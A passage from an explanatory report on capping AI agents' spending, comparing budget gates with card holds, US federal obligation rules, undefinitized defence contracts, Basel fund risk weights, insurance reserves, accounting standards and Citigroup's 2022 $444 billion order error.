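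Nabi and colleagues suggest repeating their experiment with a limit on rounds. Knowing the limit may be more useful in that case because agents can count calls more easily than tokens.

The same token cap can allow very different amounts of spending, because the price depends on the kind of token. On Opus 5.5, 100,000 tokens cost $0.02 if the model rereads them from the cache and $2.00 if it writes them. If a company sets the cap by the higher price, an agent that mostly rereads its history will reach the cap long before it spends the budget. Separate caps on input and output would leave less of the budget unused.

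A time cap has to apply to whatever generates the charge, such as a rented machine, not just to the agent. If the cloud provider shuts down two machines after three hours, and each rents for $2 an hour, the rent is at most $12, even if the agent crashes in the first minute. Storage and data transfer usually have separate charges, so they need their own limits.

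## How do finance and public spending treat amounts not yet known?

Governments, banks and insurers often commit money before they know the final bill. Some rules require them to set aside the most they could owe, others use an expected amount, and company accounts can leave an uncertain loss out of the total. Much of the difference comes from what the figure is for. Someone approving new spending needs a more cautious figure than someone reporting last year's results to investors.

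### Card holds at hotels and petrol stations

When a guest checks in, the hotel doesn't know how much the guest will spend at the bar, so it asks the guest's bank to hold an amount on the card, then charges the actual bill at the end of the stay. Suppose the hotel holds €400 and the bill comes to €330. The guest couldn't use the extra €70 during the stay. If the bill had been €450, the hotel would have had to collect the last €50 without a hold. Petrol stations and car hire companies use holds for the same reason.

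Under Article 75 of the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a bank may block funds for a card payment of unknown size only if the customer has agreed to the exact amount it will block. The bank must release the funds without undue delay once it learns the final amount, according to *Article 75*, the European Banking Authority's page on the rule. *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* (2017) contain almost the same rule for the UK.

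A new EU regulation will probably replace Article 75. The Council adopted its position in late October 2026, and the European Parliament is provisionally due to vote on 14 December, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026). Most of the changes would apply only from late 2028 or 2029. Article 61 is the successor in the April text from the Council of the EU (2026). It keeps the requirement for the customer's consent and extends the rule to credit transfers. It also requires the hold to be in proportion to what the customer can reasonably expect to pay, and the seller to report the exact amount immediately after delivery.

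A company could ask for the last of these, a prompt report of the final charge, in its supplier contracts so that its budget gate could return unused money sooner. The proportionality test suits a gate less well. In the previous section's example of a reasoning call, the gate reserved $0.50 for output that cost $0.03, which would be hard to call proportionate. But the EU rule protects people's access to their own money. A gate protects a spending cap, and reserving too much only delays the company's other work.

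A hold doesn't limit the bill, because Article 75 restricts what the bank may block, not what the hotel may charge. Under Article 62 of the new text, a customer who didn't authorise an exact amount can reclaim a payment that was higher than they could reasonably have expected, given their past spending and the circumstances. They have eight weeks to ask, and the bank can require them to prove their case. Such a refund might reduce a loss, but a gate's rules for allowing a purchase can't rely on one.

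Card networks also let a hold lapse after a set time, usually days or weeks, if the seller never sends a final charge. A gate shouldn't let holds lapse this way, because a late charge could still arrive.

### Promises without a limit in US public spending

The Antideficiency Act bars US federal employees from committing more money than Congress has provided, unless another law allows it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has often applied the Act to promises whose cost nobody knew at the time. GAO's *Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2018) deals with a financial regulator's office leases.

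The Commission had agreed to pay a share of its landlords' property taxes in New York, Washington and Chicago, whatever they turned out to be. It had also agreed to indemnify the landlords for certain losses, again without a limit. GAO concluded that the Commission broke the law by agreeing to these clauses, because a fixed budget can't cover a liability with no maximum, whatever the likely size of the tax bill.

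The Kansas City lease made the Commission pay part of the building's operating costs, but capped its share at 5% of the base rent. That was legal as long as the Commission had enough money to set aside the full 5%. With a base rent of $1 million, it would have to record a commitment of $50,000 even if it expected to pay $20,000.

GAO first asks who controls the final amount. The agency that runs the AmeriCorps service programme promised education benefits to participants who completed their service, but recorded the cost only when it paid them. In the 2002 financial year, it found that an unusually large number of participants would finish and that it didn't have enough budget left for their benefits. GAO decided that the agency should have recorded the full amount when it approved the grants, because from then on the participants' choices determined the cost.

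The same test works for agents. If an agent rents a machine by the hour and the gate can shut the machine down, the company controls the cost and can reserve one hour at a time. If a supplier decides how much to bill, the gate should reserve the contract's maximum, and refuse the purchase if the contract has none.

GAO used to let agencies record less than a contract's ceiling price. In 1995 it considered a cruise missile contract with a target price of $231.7 million and a ceiling of $261.9 million. The Air Force had recorded only the target, as GAO's decisions then allowed. Under the 2018 opinion, the Air Force would have to record the ceiling, $30.2 million more.

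A promise can also be too open-ended even if it stays within the budget. Some agreements limited an indemnity to whatever money the agency had left when a loss occurred. GAO came to oppose these too, because one large claim could use up the agency's funds for the rest of the year. In an earlier decision, GAO had accepted the objection that such a promise might be worthless to the contractor, since the money could already be gone. Similarly, if a company lets an open-ended job spend whatever remains in a team's budget, that job can stop everyone else's work without exceeding the cap.

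Officials can commit the government to unlimited costs without noticing. According to the Department of Justice's *Online Terms of Service Agreements with Open-Ended Indemnification Clauses*, an employee with authority to sign contracts violates the Antideficiency Act by accepting an unrestricted indemnity in a website's terms of service. An AI agent that signs up for a $10 online service might accept such terms for its company, and a budget control that checked only the $10 would miss the indemnity. A company could let agents use only services whose terms a person has already read.

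A company generally can't use its budget limits to leave suppliers with the losses, as the US government sometimes can. The firms that made the herbicide Agent Orange for the US military settled hundreds of veterans' injury claims, then asked the government to reimburse them. The Supreme Court refused in 1996, treating the Antideficiency Act as strong evidence that no contracting officer would have promised an open-ended indemnity, so the manufacturers bore the loss. If a company's agent overspends on model calls, the provider will generally expect payment, whatever the company's internal limit was.

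### Contracts that start before the price is agreed

When the Pentagon needs work to begin before it has negotiated a price, it can sign a contract with a not-to-exceed price and negotiate the final price while the contractor works. Until they agree, the government may normally commit no more than half of the not-to-exceed price. The limit rises to 75% once the contractor submits a qualifying proposal, which gives the government enough detail to negotiate. If the not-to-exceed price is $100 million, the government could commit up to $50 million at first and another $25 million after it receives the proposal.

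The contractor usually knows more than the government about the likely cost, so it makes sense to reward the contractor for supplying that information. If the proposal is late, the government may also withhold up to 5% of later payment requests. The contractor bears much of the risk of costs above the not-to-exceed price, because it can't count on more money unless the government agrees to raise the limit.

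Officials have relaxed these percentage limits when speed mattered more. DPC's *Class Deviation—Undefinitized Contract Actions During the National Emergency* (2020), a memo from the Pentagon's contracting policy office, lifted the 75% limit for contracts related to COVID-19. An Army rule, *5117.7404-4 Limitations on obligations*, allows up to 100% under a waiver for certain contracts related to Ukraine, Taiwan and Israel, but only as much as the contractor needs before the price is settled. The defence act for the 2026 financial year adds flexibility over costs from before the contract and from negotiations longer than 180 days, according to GovWin IQ's *Acquisition Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA*.

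Federal purchasing policy has moved the other way. Fixed prices are now the default, and agency heads must approve many other contracts above certain sizes, as the National Law Review's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Implements Fixed-Price Contracting Preference Under FAR Part 16* (2026) explains. The FAR Council, which writes the government-wide rules, also applies the approval requirement to fixed-price contracts that pay for a set amount of effort. Such a contract fixes the price of the hours but not of a finished result, much as a token cap limits an agent's usage without ensuring that it completes the job. The Pentagon is also rewriting its rules part by part, as the law firm Wiley describes in *Deconstructing the DFARS Overhaul*, so the 50% and 75% limits may change.

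A gate that releases money for an open-ended job in portions, as phone networks release credit, could also require an estimate of the remaining work. For a market study with a $20 cap, it might release $10 at the start. It could release another $5 once the agent had done some searches and listed the remaining work with a cost for each part. A person or a separate program could check that list before the gate released the rest.

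But the agent's estimate should never raise the cap. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, models usually underestimated their remaining costs. A contractor has a reason to estimate carefully because it can lose money on the agreed price if its estimate is too low, but an agent loses nothing by underestimating.

### Funds that a bank can't see into

Banks have to hold capital, which is mostly their shareholders' money, so that they can absorb losses. Under the international standards of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the minimum depends on a risk weight for each investment:

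capital = amount invested × risk weight × 8%

If a bank invests in a fund, it may not know what the fund owns. The Basel standards therefore provide three methods for different amounts of information. Suppose the bank has invested $10 million:

| What the bank knows | How it sets the risk weight | Weight in this example | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the fund owns | As if the bank owned those assets itself | 100% | $0.8 million |
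| Only what the fund's rules let it buy | As if the fund held as much as it may of the riskiest assets | 250% | $2 million |
| Neither | The fixed fallback | 1,250% | $10 million |

The fallback risk weight of 1,250%, multiplied by a capital ratio of 8%, is 100%, so the bank has to hold as much capital as it would lose if the fund became worthless. Many banks must meet a higher ratio. At 10.5%, which includes a standard buffer, the capital would be about $13.1 million, more than the $10 million the bank could lose on its investment.

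The bank's shareholders bear the cost of this caution, because they have to finance the whole investment themselves even if the fund turns out to own government bonds. That gives the bank a strong reason to get better information or avoid the fund. The bank also faces a smaller penalty for information it can't check itself. If it relies on someone else's calculation of the fund's risk weight, it generally has to multiply the result by 1.2.

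A price table could use the first two levels. The gate uses the requested model's price if it can identify the model, and can use the highest price on the provider's list if it can identify only the provider. If the provider's most expensive model cost $50 per million output tokens, the gate might reserve $0.50 instead of $0.20 for a reply of up to 10,000 tokens. That can still be too little if a newly released model costs more than any on the list, just as a fund can break its own rules about what to buy.

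The third level is harder to apply to agents. A bank knows that it has put $10 million into the fund, so it can set aside the full amount without knowing anything else. When an agent calls a metered service with no known price, there is no such figure to set aside. But the gate could use the fallback for prepaid credit. If a company buys $50 of credit from a new supplier that doesn't report usage, the gate can count all $50 as spent on the first day, which gives the team a reason to find out what its agents have used.

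### Estimating charges that nobody has reported yet

An insurer that sells car insurance for 2026 will still receive claims for 2026 accidents in 2027. It can't leave these claims out of its accounts, because it has already collected the premiums and owes the money. Insurers therefore set up reserves for claims that are "incurred but not reported", and estimate the amount from how quickly claims arrived in the past.

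Usage data that arrives late poses the same problem. Suppose a company looks at ten earlier days whose costs are now complete. They came to $600 in total, and $480 of it had appeared in the billing data after eight hours. The share normally reported after eight hours is therefore 80%. If today's data shows $40 for work done eight hours ago:

expected cost = reported cost ÷ share normally reported = $40 ÷ 0.8 = $50

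The missing $10 is the reserve. A gate with a long billing lag would do this separately for work of different ages:

| When the agents did the work | Reported so far | Share normally reported | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than a day ago | $200 | 100% | $200 |
| About eight hours ago | $40 | 80% | $50 |
| About four hours ago | $15 | 50% | $30 |
| In the past hour | $0 | 0% | Can't be calculated |

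The expected total is already $280 without the past hour, which leaves at most $20 under a cap of $300. The reported total of $255 would suggest that $45 is left.

The last row shows a weakness of the method. Dividing zero by zero gives no answer, and if even 5% of costs normally appeared within an hour, a report of $0 would produce an expected cost of $0. Insurers have the same difficulty with recent accidents, and often use a formula named after the actuaries Bornhuetter and Ferguson, who published it in 1972. It fills in the unreported part from an estimate made in advance:

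expected cost = reported cost + planned cost × share not yet reported

If the company planned to spend $20 in the past hour, the formula gives $0 + $20 × 100% = $20, which uses up the rest of the $300. If it planned to spend $60 on the work done eight hours ago, the formula gives $40 + $60 × 20% = $52, close to the first method's $50.

Both methods assume that costs are reported at the usual speed. If half the usage reports are lost, only $20 of the $50 appears, and dividing by 80% gives an estimate of $25. The second formula gives $32, which is closer but still too low. The lost reports lower both estimates just when the gate should be stricter. An insurer can make the same mistake if its claims office falls behind and the backlog looks like a drop in accidents.

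The $50 is also an average. If the share reported after eight hours has ranged from 70% to 90% on past days, the true cost could be from about $44 to $57, and a gate designed to be cautious would use $57. Insurers bear the loss if their reserves are too small, so regulators don't let them rely on the average alone. EU rules require them to add a risk margin to their best estimate and hold additional capital.

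The true amount could still exceed $57, because an agent that got stuck in an expensive loop half an hour ago won't appear in the billing data or the plan. To rule out an overshoot, the gate still needs the earlier calculation based on the agents' highest spending rate. The insurance method is more useful for forecasts and early warnings, where a worst-case figure would cause constant false alarms.

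### Why company accounts can leave out an unknown loss

Accounting rules are much less cautious. Under US accounting standards (GAAP), a company that will probably lose a lawsuit must record the loss if it can reasonably estimate the amount. If it can't, it explains the case in a note to its accounts and leaves the loss out of its profit figure. The international standard, IAS 37, has a similar rule but treats cases where no reliable estimate is possible as extremely rare.

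The rules also differ when a company can estimate only a range. Suppose a claim will cost between $2 million and $10 million, and no amount in the range is more likely than another:

| Rule | Amount recorded |
|---|---|
| US GAAP | $2 million, with a note about the possible further loss |
| IAS 37 | $6 million, the middle of the range |
| GAO's rule for a federal agency whose liability has a $10 million cap | $10 million |

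Recording less than the worst outcome makes sense in company accounts because investors want a realistic picture. If every company recorded the worst outcome of every lawsuit, profits would look too low. Managers could also record too large a loss in a good year and reverse it later to raise profits in a bad one. The event behind the lawsuit has already happened, so leaving the loss out of the accounts doesn't make it larger. Investors can still read the note to the accounts and judge the risk.

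None of this applies when a gate approves spending, because the agent can spend any money the gate leaves out of the total. The Oceans LLM gateway reports unpriced calls but doesn't count them toward the budget, so it in effect uses an accounting rule to authorise spending.

US public spending had the same confusion for decades. In 1963 the Federal Aviation Agency wanted to rent aircraft and take on the risk of losing them, so that the owners could drop their insurance and charge less. GAO allowed this because the agency could never owe more than an aircraft's market value. But GAO reasoned that a possible loss was too uncertain to count as an obligation, and barred the agency from recording anything until an aircraft was lost or damaged. An agency with $10 million left could therefore promise to replace an $8 million aircraft and still appear to have $10 million available. GAO's 2018 opinion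 rejected this approach and requires an agency to record the most it could owe when it makes the promise.

A company can keep one total for its monthly forecast and another for its gate. If a call that timed out could have cost up to $0.40 and similar calls usually cost $0.24, the forecast should include $0.24 and the gate should count $0.40. When the real charge arrives, it replaces both amounts.

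### How a missing price hid a $444 billion order

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares and almost sold $444 billion. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for their value in dollars. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so the system created a basket of orders for the larger amount.

One field on the screen normally showed the basket's value, but the data feed that supplied the index price wasn't working. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the system used a price of −1 instead. It multiplied 58 million units by −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader was expecting to see 58 million and went ahead. Other fields showed the correct value, but the trader didn't check them.

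In an automated budget gate, a price of −1 would do even more harm than a false zero, which leaves a charge out of the total. A negative price would lower the total with every call, so the agent's remaining budget would grow as it spent. Programmers sometimes use −1 to mean "no value" because it can't be a real price. That is safe only if every program that reads the price checks for −1 before doing any arithmetic.

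The system warned the trader in a pop-up with 711 messages, of which only the first 18 were visible. Baskets over $100 million triggered a warning that the trader could override. This warning appeared, but because the system lacked a price, it read only, "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found", where "Wave notional" means the value of the whole basket. The trader would have had to scroll to the bottom of the list to read it, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's other main financial regulator. Instead, the trader clicked "Override soft warnings" and then accepted a final confirmation that showed about $196 billion.

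The controls that didn't depend on the trader stopped most of the basket:

| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The system blocked orders above $2 billion or 200 million shares | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading program rejected orders because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Four automatic controls suspended orders during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders stayed open until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

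The limit of 200 million shares didn't depend on a price, so a missing price couldn't disable it. It is also encouraging that at least some of the seven rejected orders were blocked because data was missing. The trading program was selling the basket gradually over the day, which left time to notice the mistake. The trader spotted it after about 11 minutes and cancelled the orders at 09:10. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it a total of about £61.6 million.

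Both regulators criticised Citigroup for having no firm limit on the value of a whole basket. Its New York desk had a $4 billion limit, and the London desk added the same one eleven days after the incident. The FCA concluded that such a limit would have stopped every order, but that depends on how the system would have valued the basket. A limit that relied on the missing index price would have needed a rule to refuse baskets it couldn't value, or another way to value them. Adding up the individual orders would have worked, since the final confirmation showed a total of $196 billion.
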